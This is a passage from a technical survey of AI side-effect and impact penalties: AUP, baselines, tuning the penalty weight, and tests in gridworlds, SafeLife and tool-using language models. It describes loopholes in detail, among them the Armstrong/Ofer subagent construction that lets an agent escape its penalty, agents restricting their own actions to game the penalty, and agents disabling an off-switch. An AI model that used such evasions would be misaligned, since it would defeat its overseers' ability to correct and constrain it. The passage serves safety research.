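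*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds a penalty for creating agents that do not accept correction, or that might create such agents. The analysis assumes that the set of actions that do this is known, and the paper leaves a full definition of which actions create a new agent to others. For the near future, it suggests approximating the set by actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. This approximation would cover a language model fine-tuning its successor, but it would not cover the boulder, and probably not the cart.

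Designers may be able to influence which subagents an agent prefers without defining what a subagent is. In a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that runs a car factory can build a second assembly line controlled by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops when the main agent signals it, and the other keeps building petrol cars regardless. One version of the main agent was indifferent about building the unstoppable kind, while a version with a different design avoided it.

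*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility will have a similar effect. When resources are limited and the future is uncertain, an agent that must stay able to do many things has a reason to build only subagents it can stop or redirect. This fits Armstrong's finding that losses-only penalties favour obedient subagents. But the paper adds that building an unstoppable subagent can be a winning move in some competitive situations. The prediction is also little reassurance under a gains-only penalty, where a subagent is worth building because it is disobedient.

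### Paying for fewer choices

The agent that blocks its own turning restricts its own later choices, which is odd for a planner. Armstrong calls an agent *time-inconsistent* if it would give up reward now to do this. Other parties could exploit such an agent by charging it for restrictions that bring it no real advantage.

His example is a robot that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a blue button eight squares to the east. The straight path passes three squares north of a red button, and both ends of the path are seven moves from that button. AUP uses the red button as its only auxiliary goal. The robot can block itself from moving south for a chosen number of turns, and doing so takes no time.

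Suppose γ is 0.9, the penalty weight is 1, and the penalties are neither scaled nor discounted. On the straight path, the robot's attainable utility for the red button rises from 0.9^7 to 0.9^3 and then falls back. AUP counts both changes, so the penalty is 2 × (0.729 − 0.478) = 0.50. If the robot first blocks "south" for twelve turns, it can't reach the red button before turn 15, because it must wait out the block and then make three moves south. Its attainable utility immediately drops to 0.9^15 = 0.21, for a penalty of 0.27. After that, neither walking nor waiting changes the earliest possible arrival, so the walk adds no further penalty.

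| What the robot does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the blue button | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks "south" for twelve turns, then walks | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The robot's best strategy is to accept a penalty of 0.27 to rule out moves it would never have made, since it had no reason to press the red button. It still takes the same path past the button.

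Armstrong's example works with the starting-state and inaction baselines as well as the stepwise baseline. With the first two, the robot would give up reward to make sure that it could not reach the red button in fewer than seven turns. The choice of baseline had been considered a possible cause of the problem, partly because the stepwise baseline starts afresh at every step. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, by Vika (2020), the name under which Victoria Krakovna posts, had also just started a discussion of how baselines affect these penalties.

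Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the maximum over the agent's own policies. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, the baseline state does not depend on what the agent has actually done. If the penalty depends only on that state and the current one, it is an ordinary reward function, and an agent maximising it has no reason to restrict its own future actions. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty also depends on the previous state, but it is still an ordinary reward function. An attainable utility is different because it depends on the set of actions available to the agent. Removing an action from that set may lower the maximum even though nothing else in the world has changed.

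A designer therefore cannot remove the incentive by changing the baseline. A penalty that counts wet servers is calculated without taking a maximum over the robot's policies, so blocking its own tipping action reduces the penalty only by preventing the robot from tipping the bucket, which is a useful result.

Armstrong himself qualifies the result. One can describe the robot as having entered a new state in which "south" does nothing, rather than as having lost the action "south". The set of actions is then fixed, and the robot counts as time-consistent because it is only choosing which state to be in. But it behaves exactly as before, so an agent can be consistent in the technical sense and still restrict itself.

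Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, responded that AUP's reward depends on the current state and action, which normally makes an agent time-consistent. The example is an exception because the restriction changes the penalty but is outside the formal description of the environment. If the designer includes the restriction, the state needs an extra variable that records whether the robot's actions are restricted. The reward then depends on that variable, and Shah objects that intuitively it should not.

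A reader commenting on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* questioned whether such free restrictions exist. If an agent can break its own legs, the reader argued, a proper model of the environment should list that among its actions, and leaving it out is a separate mistake. This is a fair criticism of the free action in the example, but the agent would still have a reason to take the action if it were listed. Another commenter thought the incentive could be useful, because it might lead an agent to become more capable in one narrow way instead of gaining power in general, which is what the designer wants. The timed lid is a restriction of this kind, but the formula doesn't favour it over the block in the robot's software.

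### The agent's own goal as the auxiliary reward

Turner proposed a fix in February 2020. He began with the auxiliary reward from the off-switch example, which the agent gets for staying switched on, as a rough measure of power. A clever agent could build a machine that watches it and restrains it whenever it tries to maximise survival. Its measured ability to survive would stay the same while its ability to pursue its real task grew without limit. This is the subagent trick again, and it works because the ability the designer measures is different from the one the agent needs for its task.

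Turner proposed closing the gap by using the task reward R as the auxiliary reward. He reasoned that an agent gains power to do better at R, so penalising it for doing so removes the motive. An agent that builds a machine to limit its ability to pursue R also limits its own success, because it can never attain more reward with the penalty than without it.

After several further changes, the agent's reward is

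R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(E[V_R(s′) | a] − E[V_R(s′) | ∅], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

The numerator compares what the agent could earn from the next state onwards after taking action a with what it could earn after a no-op. It leaves out reward collected on the current step, so the agent can collect reward now without a penalty as long as its prospects don't improve. The numerator counts only gains, because many cautious policies let the agent's prospects decline and Turner saw no reason to discourage them.

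The denominator is what the agent would lose by wasting one step. AUP's original scaling made the penalty shrink as the agent grew more powerful. Turner thinks the last gains are the dangerous ones. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of the achievable reward by being more useful, but getting from 90% to 99% probably means taking power away from people. The new denominator is also small, so small gains still noticeably affect the penalty. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

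Turner checked the equation in one environment, the off-switch gridworld from the earlier AUP work. The original version disabled its off-switch and completed the level whenever the penalty weight λ was 1 or less. Almost all of its penalty came from finishing the level, which ended its access to every auxiliary reward. Finishing earned a reward of 1 and a penalty of about λ, so it was worthwhile up to λ = 1. The new version incurs no penalty for finishing, only for following the best route beforehand. It disables the switch only when λ is 0.125 or less, so the designer can set λ much lower before this happens. The test provides little evidence about whether the agent remains useful above that weight, or how it would behave in a richer environment.

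### Objections to the repair

The subagent problem survived all of these changes. Turner published Armstrong's objection along with the proposal, and credited a commenter called Ofer with raising the issue first. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a subagent that will pursue R for it. It arranges the following:

- If the subagent is finished on turn N, it holds everything up for one turn and then maximises R.
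- If the agent pauses once, so that the subagent is finished on turn N + 1, it starts maximising R immediately.

The work on R begins at the same time either way, so continuing to build is worth no more than pausing for a turn, and no step of the building incurs a penalty. Once the subagent is finished, the agent takes only no-ops and incurs no further penalty, while the subagent pursues R unpenalised. Turner's argument that an agent wouldn't build a machine to hold itself back doesn't apply here, because this machine holds the agent back for only one turn.

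Armstrong concluded that AUP fails whenever an agent can add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions, and Turner basically agreed. He thought the inaction comparison was the next part of the design to fix. Turner wrote that he would be surprised if this problem proved fatal, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be solvable. But the problem had survived so many revisions that he saw this as some evidence that it was harder.

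Krakovna's more basic objection was that the agent's own reward usually does not cover what people care about, while random auxiliary rewards have a decent chance of doing so. If the agent's own reward did cover it, no penalty would be needed. She described an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. A penalty based on the AI's own reward would be zero for the resulting pandemic if the pandemic didn't help it design more viruses, but reading a biology textbook would incur a penalty. Similarly, a mopping robot that soaks the servers gets no better at mopping, so the penalty would not discourage the spill. Krakovna concluded that this version of the penalty cannot prevent side effects even in principle.

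Turner accepted that this penalty would do badly in SafeLife, where wrecking patterns gives an agent no power over anyone. He was concerned with superintelligent agents, and he conjectured that catastrophes from such agents come from seeking power. He considered random auxiliary rewards inadequate against that danger because an agent could use a subagent or similar device to keep its ability to earn them constant. Krakovna was not convinced by the conjecture, because pandemics and accidental nuclear war do not require anyone to take over the world, and a very capable AI could presumably set one off by accident.

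She also suspected, following an argument of Shah's, that the agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the bucket robot is nine moves from finishing its mopping, with a reward of 1 on the last move and γ = 0.9. With n moves left, its prospects are worth 0.9^(n−1), and wasting a step would reduce them by a tenth. Moving forward improves its future prospects, compared with waiting, by a tenth of 0.9^(n−2). Dividing this gain by the loss from a wasted step gives 1/0.9, or 1.11, however far the robot has to go. Each of the first eight moves therefore incurs a penalty of 1.11λ, and the last incurs none because there is nothing left to earn. Mopping more slowly or gently would not reduce the penalty, so if the totals are not discounted, the robot mops at full speed when λ is below about 0.11 and stays where it is when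 λ is above that.

Shah thought the repair had removed AUP's main advantage, which is that a set of separate auxiliary rewards gives a good, if imperfect, indication of an agent's power. With only R left, the instruction becomes roughly "optimise R, but not in the long run", and he would prefer simpler ways to limit how hard an agent optimises. Turner compared the instruction to that of a manager who wants plenty of paperclips this month but will fire anyone who expands production capacity. Shah replied that this is clear only because the manager has named what is forbidden, and that it still leaves unclear whether the employee may repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to better steel.

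Krakovna suggested a test to help decide the matter. An agent has to put a strawberry on a plate, and it can do so by taking over the world, do so without taking over the world, or do nothing. At some value of λ, the repair would need to make the agent deliver the strawberry without taking over the world, instead of going straight from takeover to inaction. Turner later conceded that his preliminary equations did not work as well as one would like, but still thought a better version might exist.

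All these loopholes also assume an agent that understands its penalty and searches for the plan with the highest total reward. Turner has since added a warning that his proposal treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works. If he is right, a trained agent might never look for these loopholes, but training would still reinforce any that it happened to find.

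*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and keeps its many auxiliary measures, but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and the fixed λ with one adjusted during operation. A score need not contain a maximum over the agent's policies. If it doesn't, Armstrong's analysis implies that the agent gains nothing by restricting its own options, but the score also doesn't measure what the agent could do if it tried.

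## Setting the penalty's strength and testing trained agents

Every penalty described so far has a weight, λ, and even a well-designed penalty fails if the weight is wrong. If λ is too low, the agent does the damage despite the penalty, and if it is too high, the agent avoids the task along with the damage. Lindner and colleagues add that λ usually also has to convert units, because there is no natural exchange rate between task reward and, say, kilograms of waste.

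A common procedure is to start with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, lower it in steps, and stop as soon as the agent does useful work. Turner and colleagues suggest this for AUP because it reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. But the procedure is safe only if, as the weight falls, the agent comes to favour the useful plan before any catastrophic one.

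### When lowering the weight is safe

Suppose a fault in the mopping robot's reward function rewards it for wet floors. It gets 1 for mopping, 3 for flooding the server room and 0 for doing nothing, which incurs no penalty. The robot chooses the plan with the highest reward minus λ × penalty. If mopping incurs a penalty of 0.5, the robot prefers it to doing nothing once λ falls below 1/0.5 = 2. Whether the robot mops or floods the room at lower values of λ depends on the penalty for flooding. The table gives three invented cases.

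| Penalty for flooding | Robot does nothing | Robot mops | Robot floods the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ above 2 | λ from 0.21 to 2 | λ below 0.21 |
| 2 | λ above 2 | λ from 1.33 to 2 | λ below 1.33 |
| 1.2 | λ above 2.5 | never | λ below 2.5 |

In the bottom row, the robot goes straight from doing nothing to flooding the room, although flooding incurs more than twice the penalty for mopping. Let the useful plan have reward u and penalty p, and let the catastrophic plan have reward U and penalty P. As λ falls, the useful plan comes first only if

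P/p > U/u

Flooding earns three times as much as mopping, so its penalty has to be more than three times as large. If it is, the robot is useful and safe when the penalty's strength, λ, lies between (U − u)/(P − p) and u/p, where U and P are the reward and penalty for flooding, and u and p are those for mopping.

One of the designer's steps also has to land in that range. Suppose the designer starts at λ = 4 and halves it each time. At λ = 2, the robot still gains nothing by mopping. At λ = 1, it mops if the penalty for flooding is 10, but floods the room if that penalty is 2. Lindner and colleagues warn that, with a fixed step size, every attempt may jump from a weight that causes inaction to one that causes unsafe behaviour. They also cite Armstrong and Levinstein, who observe that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. Halving cannot miss the range if its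 upper end is more than twice its lower end. The upper end is about nine times the lower end in the top row of the table, but only one and a half times in the middle row.

Partial plans can narrow the range further. Suppose the robot can also mop half the floor, for a reward of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1. It then mops the whole floor only if the extra 0.3 in reward exceeds λ times the extra 0.4 in penalty, which requires λ below 0.75 instead of 2. A designer who wants the whole floor mopped has to set λ closer to the dangerous weights than one who would accept half.

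The designer doesn't have to list every plan if they know an upper limit on how many times as much reward a catastrophic plan could earn as the useful one, and a lower limit on how many times as much it would be penalised. Capping the task reward helps set the upper limit. If no plan can earn more than 1 and the useful plan earns 0.4, a catastrophic plan earns at most 2.5 times as much, so a penalty more than 2.5 times the useful plan's is enough.

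*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves a related result. Suppose every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action beats the default action by more than B in the agent's own score. Then the agent takes no harmful action if λ is at least B/κ. For the robot with a flooding penalty of 10, this threshold is 3/10 = 0.3, and at that weight it mops. But if a harmful action has a penalty of zero, raising λ does not discourage it.

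The designer also needs somewhere to test each weight without putting real servers at risk. Lindner and colleagues recommend a series of test environments that increasingly resemble the one where the agent will work. Most published tests use environments much simpler than an office.

### Five small environments

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these penalties mainly in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, each with one side effect that the task reward ignores:

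- *Options*: pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent cannot get it out again.
- *Damage*: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- *Correction*: disabling the off-switch, which would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches its goal.
- *Offset*: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- *Interference*: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

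In each trial, the agent trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Its final policy then scored 1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect, and the scores were averaged over 50 trials. The agent never saw the −2. Completing the task without the side effect scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and completing it with the side effect scores −1. In Correction, the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score is 0.

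The *model-free* AUP agent learned everything from experience and compared each action with a single no-op. Turner and colleagues also tested agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. Most of these used the auxiliary values the model-free agent had learned, but calculated the penalty with inaction rollouts that ran to the ninth step. The researchers changed one design choice at a time to see which ones mattered. A tick means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

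| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP with planning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| – with starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| – with inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| – counting losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model-free AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

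The failures mostly match the incentives the theory predicts. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocks the pallet, and with the inaction baseline, it puts the vase back. When the penalty counts only losses, the agent disables the off-switch. The agent without a penalty passes Offset and Interference because it has no reason to undo its work or stop the pallet. Those two environments therefore test whether a penalty creates new problems, while the other three test whether it prevents problems that occur without one.

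Relative reachability does worse than AUP here, but the two were tested with different settings. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and these choices explain both of its failures. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains.

The model-free agent fails Correction because its comparison covers only one step ahead, so disabling the switch incurs very little penalty. It leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, but then it also never finishes a level, because ending the episode at the goal earns 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. At the default λ of 0.67, finishing a level still gives it a net gain of 0.33.

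The designer can therefore start at λ = 1 and lower it from there, even though the auxiliary rewards are random and the environments differ. In Options, the agent starts to push the crate into the corner when λ becomes small. But the limit of 1 depends on the goal giving a reward of 1 and ending the episode. A mopping robot that keeps its abilities after finishing the floor would have a different limit.

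The 30 auxiliary rewards were more than the agent needed: as mentioned earlier, five were enough to protect the crate.

### Three baselines and three measures

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three measures of change. The measures were attainable utility, relative reachability, and *unreachability*, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less during the first 9,000 and not at all during the last 1,000. The researchers ran 20 random seeds and scaled the results so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour.

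| Environment | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | Only unreachability does well | All do well | All do well |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | All do well | Most versions put the vase back | All do well |
| Box near a corner | 0 | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails |

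With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility do well in all three environments. This partly supports the expectation that relative reachability would match AUP if it shared AUP's design choices. In the sushi environment, the agent with the unreachability penalty avoids interfering only by accident. It can never return to the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect its behaviour.

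The box is the only one of these three environments where the agent behaves badly without a penalty. In the other two, a penalty can improve the agent's behaviour only slightly but can make it much worse.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's real preferences. This makes the comparison fair, since no penalty loses because of a poorly chosen weight. But a designer who could calculate that measure for a real task could use it as the reward. The results show that a suitable weight exists for the successful combinations, but a designer without that measure might not find it.

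The tuning may also explain why the two studies disagree. Turner and colleagues found that AUP with the starting-state baseline disables the off-switch, while Krakovna and colleagues found that none of their penalties with that baseline does. Turner and colleagues used a weight of λ = 0.67 and reported that their agent would leave the switch alone above λ = 1. Krakovna and colleagues were free to pick a higher weight. They had no results of their own for the off-switch with the stepwise baseline, because their rollout calculations assumed a deterministic environment.

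These gridworlds all make the choice of weight easier than it might be in practice. Pushing the crate into the corner saves the agent a few steps in reaching a reward it would get anyway. At Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, arriving two steps sooner makes the reward worth less than 1% more. The harmful plan therefore earns almost the same as the safe one, so its penalty has to be only slightly larger than the safe plan's. The tests do not cover a reward so badly wrong that causing damage earns three times as much as doing the job.

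### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presented a harder test, which scores agents on both reward and side effects. A small disturbance in its levels can spread unpredictably. In a 2020 NeurIPS paper, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Three tasks rewarded the agent for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas, and the fourth rewarded it for removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on the green cells.

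To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the level had run without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the side-effect score. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and trained agents on each set with five random seeds. They scored the agents on the same levels used in training.

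The AUP agent had a single auxiliary reward, the compressed summary of its observations described earlier. The penalty's weight rose steadily during training, from 0.001 to 0.1. The next table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easiest version | Higher | 28% |
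| Grey cells, more green cells to avoid | Lower | 63% |
| Grey cells, new yellow cells appearing at random | 111% of the unpenalised reward | 39% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The method was weakest in the second and fourth rows. When there were more green cells, the AUP agent earned less and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for the unpenalised agent. In the red-cell task, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage.

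Turner and colleagues then tried different weights on the easiest task. In these runs, the default settings removed about half of the side effects, compared with nearly three quarters in the earlier runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even for this one task.

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
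| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

A designer who started at λ = 5 and worked down would first see an agent that never moves. As the weight falls, the agent gradually does more of its task and more damage, and at no weight does it complete the whole task without damage. To keep at least 90% of the unpenalised agent's reward, the designer would have to lower λ to 0.1 and accept half of that agent's damage. These weights are not comparable with those from the gridworlds, because the SafeLife version of AUP does not divide the penalty by Scale.

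AUP performed worse with more auxiliary rewards. With four, the agent earned only 9.6 and scored 3.77 for side effects, so it lost most of its reward and prevented little damage. With eight, it earned almost nothing. AUP was also less effective when every training episode used a new level. Its best setting then matched the unpenalised agent's reward but reduced side effects by only 22%.

### Tests since 2020

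Most later tests with neural networks changed the penalty as well as the agent. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the original design. Its agent used a neural network to choose actions in six small gridworlds, where it could smash water vats to shorten its path. The agent lost reward if an action left it less able to pursue random auxiliary rewards than doing nothing would have.

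In the simplest layout, 99.5% of the vats stayed intact with this penalty, compared with 3.8% without it. In a more complicated layout, the penalty raised the figure only from 50% to 67%. When the researchers put a person inside a vat that blocked the shortest path, the unpenalised agent rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes because it smashed everything in its way. The penalised agent did so in only 0.3%, because a penalty on lost abilities discourages breaking the vat even when someone is drowning in it. Tong and colleagues restored the rescues by adding a separate reward for benefits to the other person.

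Their complete method gave nearly the same results in most layouts with weights between 1 and 20. Only the lowest weight was clearly too weak in some layouts. So the useful range is not always narrow. Each step in these gridworlds reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, so smashing a vat to save a few steps gains it very little reward, and a wide range of penalties can outweigh that gain.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested an execution penalty on small language models learning to carry out tasks with software tools. They checked each action against a fixed set of rules and deducted reward for specific violations, such as running a command that destroys files. The main test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. A model with four billion parameters committed 3.71 violations per episode when training rewarded only success, and 0.66 when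 training also penalised violations. The penalised model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not reduce violations by doing less.

But the model completed only about one task in ten with either kind of training, so the result does not show that a capable agent would keep its abilities. Li and Shi also had to identify the violations by hand. On a set of simpler tasks, the penalty worked reliably only when they also rewarded the permitted alternative and started training with a few demonstrations of correct behaviour.

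Their experiments also show how a penalty can lead to inaction during training. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. Early on, every attempt may fail and so receive the same task reward. If the attempts contain zero, one, two and three violations, the penalty alone determines which ones become more likely, and the surest way to avoid violations is to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success, task success fell to zero in every run.

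A designer who compares finished agents should start with a high weight, because it is better for the first agent deployed to be too cautious than too reckless. Within a training run, the weight may need to start low, because an agent that faces a high weight from its first step may learn to stand still before it discovers how to do the task. In the SafeLife experiments, λ increased as training went on. This is reasonable in a simulator, where early damage is harmless, but Turner and colleagues note that an AUP agent can still make damaging mistakes while it is training.

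Another approach is to keep adjusting the weight after deployment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* points out that AUP includes no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety. Its method raises λ after each observed harm and lowers it slightly after each harmless step:

new λ = λ + η(loss − target)

The number η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1, a target loss of 0.1 and a loss of 1 for a violation, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation.

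The researchers applied this to a language model playing a text adventure in which some choices are unethical. Without a penalty, 21.5% of its steps involved avoidable violations. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average game reward fell from 54 to 49. The penalty came from scores that other language models gave to each option, so the experiment did not test penalising an agent for what it could do.

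The method also searches for λ in the opposite direction from usual. In the game, λ started at zero and rose only after the agent had done something wrong. This is acceptable when the designer can tolerate some rate of minor violations, but it does not protect against a disaster that must not happen even once. The researchers describe the method as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

Automatic feedback may reduce harm without a stronger penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, penalising harmful favours also made agents less cooperative. The researchers also tried telling agents automatically about errors that their earlier changes had caused. The results suggest that this can help agents keep granting favours but do so more safely.

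### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an execution penalty with an availability penalty while keeping the baseline fixed. Krakovna and colleagues hold the baseline fixed, but all three of their measures concern what the agent can reach. Li and Shi test only an execution penalty.

The SafeLife study comes closest. Its Naive agent lost reward for every cell that differed from its initial state, which is an execution penalty. In the red-cell task and the grey-cell task with more green cells, Naive caused less damage than AUP but also earned less reward. Where yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing. But Naive used the starting state as its baseline, while AUP used a no-op, so Naive could lose reward for yellow cells it had not caused. This failure may therefore be due more to the baseline than to penalising changes in the world.

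A cleaner experiment could use the bucket robot. Both penalties would use the stepwise inaction baseline and compare the same two inaction rollouts, one after the robot's action and one after a no-op. The execution penalty would count any additional wet servers in the rollout after the action, and the availability penalty would measure any increase in the robot's ability to wet them. Because the penalties have different units, the researchers would try many weights for each and compare robots that earn the same task reward.

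The two penalties should lead to different behaviour when something unexpected goes wrong. Suppose the robot never stumbles in training, but in testing it stumbles and spills its bucket on 5% of trips past the servers. A robot with the execution penalty has no reason to avoid the short route past the servers, so 200 trips would produce about ten spills. With a high enough weight, the availability penalty would make the robot take the long route, and the servers would stay dry. In another version, a faulty task reward would increase when the robot soaked the servers. Here the execution penalty should do better, because an availability penalty based only on the ability to spill would be only slightly higher for pouring water on the servers than for approaching them. A further version could let the robot block its own tipping action, to test whether it does so just to reduce its penalty.

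The equivalent change in SafeLife would be to give Naive the same no-op baseline as AUP. The researchers would also need a different measure of success. The existing score favours Naive because it counts disturbed green cells, which is very close to what Naive's penalty counts. They could instead check whether another agent can still complete a new task in the level afterwards.

The bucket experiment would be worth running twice, once with robots that plan using exact values and once with robots that learn. The planners' behaviour would show what each penalty encourages in principle, and comparing it with the learners' behaviour would show whether training produces something different.

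### From optimal policies to trained agents

Most of the theory behind these penalties concerns *optimal policies*, which earn the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues say their gridworld study examines the consequences of such policies. Turner later cautioned that a reward function shapes a trained agent but doesn't necessarily become its goal.

The difference is how the agent uses the reward. An agent that plans with an explicit penalty, like the nine-step planners, calculates the penalty for each option and chooses accordingly. In most neural network training, the reward only determines how the network changes, making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely in similar situations and behaviour that earned a low reward less likely. Li and Shi likewise describe their penalty as directly reducing the probability of a particular bad action in the context where it occurs.

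While the SafeLife agent was training, a separate network estimated its attainable utility, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate the penalty. The trained agent chooses its actions without using that network. It may have learned something general about keeping options open, or it may have learned only to walk around green shapes. Either way, it would earn the same score in a level where only green shapes are fragile.

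The SafeLife results show that trained agents can depart from the theory. An optimal agent without a penalty must earn at least as much task reward as one with a penalty, because it could always copy the penalised agent's behaviour. But in two of the four tasks, the AUP agent earned more. The unpenalised agent was therefore not optimal, and the penalty must have changed how well the agent learned. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards the task, although the auxiliary reward contained no information about the task.

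The bucket robot is calculated to switch to the long route once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 0.58, but the calculation assumes it always chooses the plan with the highest total. A trained robot might switch at a different weight, or keep to the short route because it didn't try the long one often enough in training. Two training runs with the same λ could also produce different behaviour, so the designer has to test each trained agent instead of relying on the calculated threshold.

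A trained agent may never find the loopholes described earlier, but it may also not behave as the proofs guarantee. A proof that the best policy leaves the off-switch alone does not show that a trained agent will. The more thoroughly an agent searches for plans that earn the most reward, the better the results about optimal policies will predict what it does.

A designer can test what an agent has learned by changing the features that usually accompany the penalty. In SafeLife, the designer could make the fragile patterns blue, or put the agent in new levels where a harmless-looking move destroys something valuable. An agent that has learned to preserve its options should still be careful if it can tell what is fragile, while one that has learned to avoid green cells would walk straight through the fragile patterns.

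## Protecting other people's options instead

AUP and relative reachability use the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a building where the two differ. A locked mail room has a single key, which has to hang in Room 1, Room 2 or a common area. The learning agent can enter every room. Of the five other agents, two can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area.

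Suppose the key hangs in the common area and the agent moves it to Room 1. The agent can still fetch it at any time, so its own attainable utility for collecting packages barely changes. AUP would add almost no penalty, even though three of the five others can no longer collect a package. The proxy can also wrongly penalise an action that helps someone. If a robot gives its only key to a person, the person gains the abilities that the robot loses, but AUP penalises the robot for the loss.

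A designer could instead reward the agent directly for the options other people have. If that worked well enough, the designer might not need to limit the agent's own abilities.

### Adding other agents' prospects to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent finishes its task before the others act. On its last step, which leads to the final state s′, it receives

α₁ × task reward + γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

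Each V is a value function that gives the return someone else can expect if the agent leaves the world in state s′, and P(V) is the probability of that function. The designer doesn't have to know how many others there are, because the functions can belong to different agents or represent different guesses about one. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called *caring coefficients*, and if α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

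This formula rewards the agent for improving other agents' prospects as well as for preserving them. To count only losses, the designer can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the value of the starting state.

The others follow policies they already have, so V includes only what they are expected to get under those policies, which may be less than they could get. If none of the value functions involves collecting a package, the agent loses no reward by hiding the key. A second version therefore considers skills, listing the states in which someone could start using each one. The agent earns α₂ times the probability that the next skill anyone tries is available.

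In the mail room, where each step lowers the agent's reward by 1, the agent leaves the key in Room 1 at α₂ = 1, in Room 2 at α₂ = 5 and in the common area at α₂ = 25. The coefficient determines how many extra steps the agent will take to give others access. At α₂ = 25, it will take up to five extra steps to give access to the last fifth of the agents.

In another experiment, two agents worked at the same time, and both needed the same key to make a box. The learning agent received a share α₂ of the other's reward.

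| α₂ | What the learning agent does | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The lower threshold is 1/90, because returning the key sets the learning agent back by 1 and spares the other agent a loss of 90. The learning agent therefore needs very little concern for the other agent to return the key.

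Protecting other people's options is harder when their interests conflict. In a third example, one agent loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden. If the learning agent gives this loss a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it also spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer path.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how a designer would get realistic value functions and how to compare agents whose rewards have different scales. The formula can also give the agent a reason never to finish its task, because if its actions have left others with negative prospects, it avoids the penalty for as long as it keeps working.

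### Measuring what people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do without value functions for particular people. Their robot has no task reward and doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It is rewarded for human power, which they calculate for each person as follows:

1. List the goals the person might have. Each goal is a set of states they might want to reach.
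2. For each goal, predict how the person would act if they had it, allowing for habits, mistakes and limited information.
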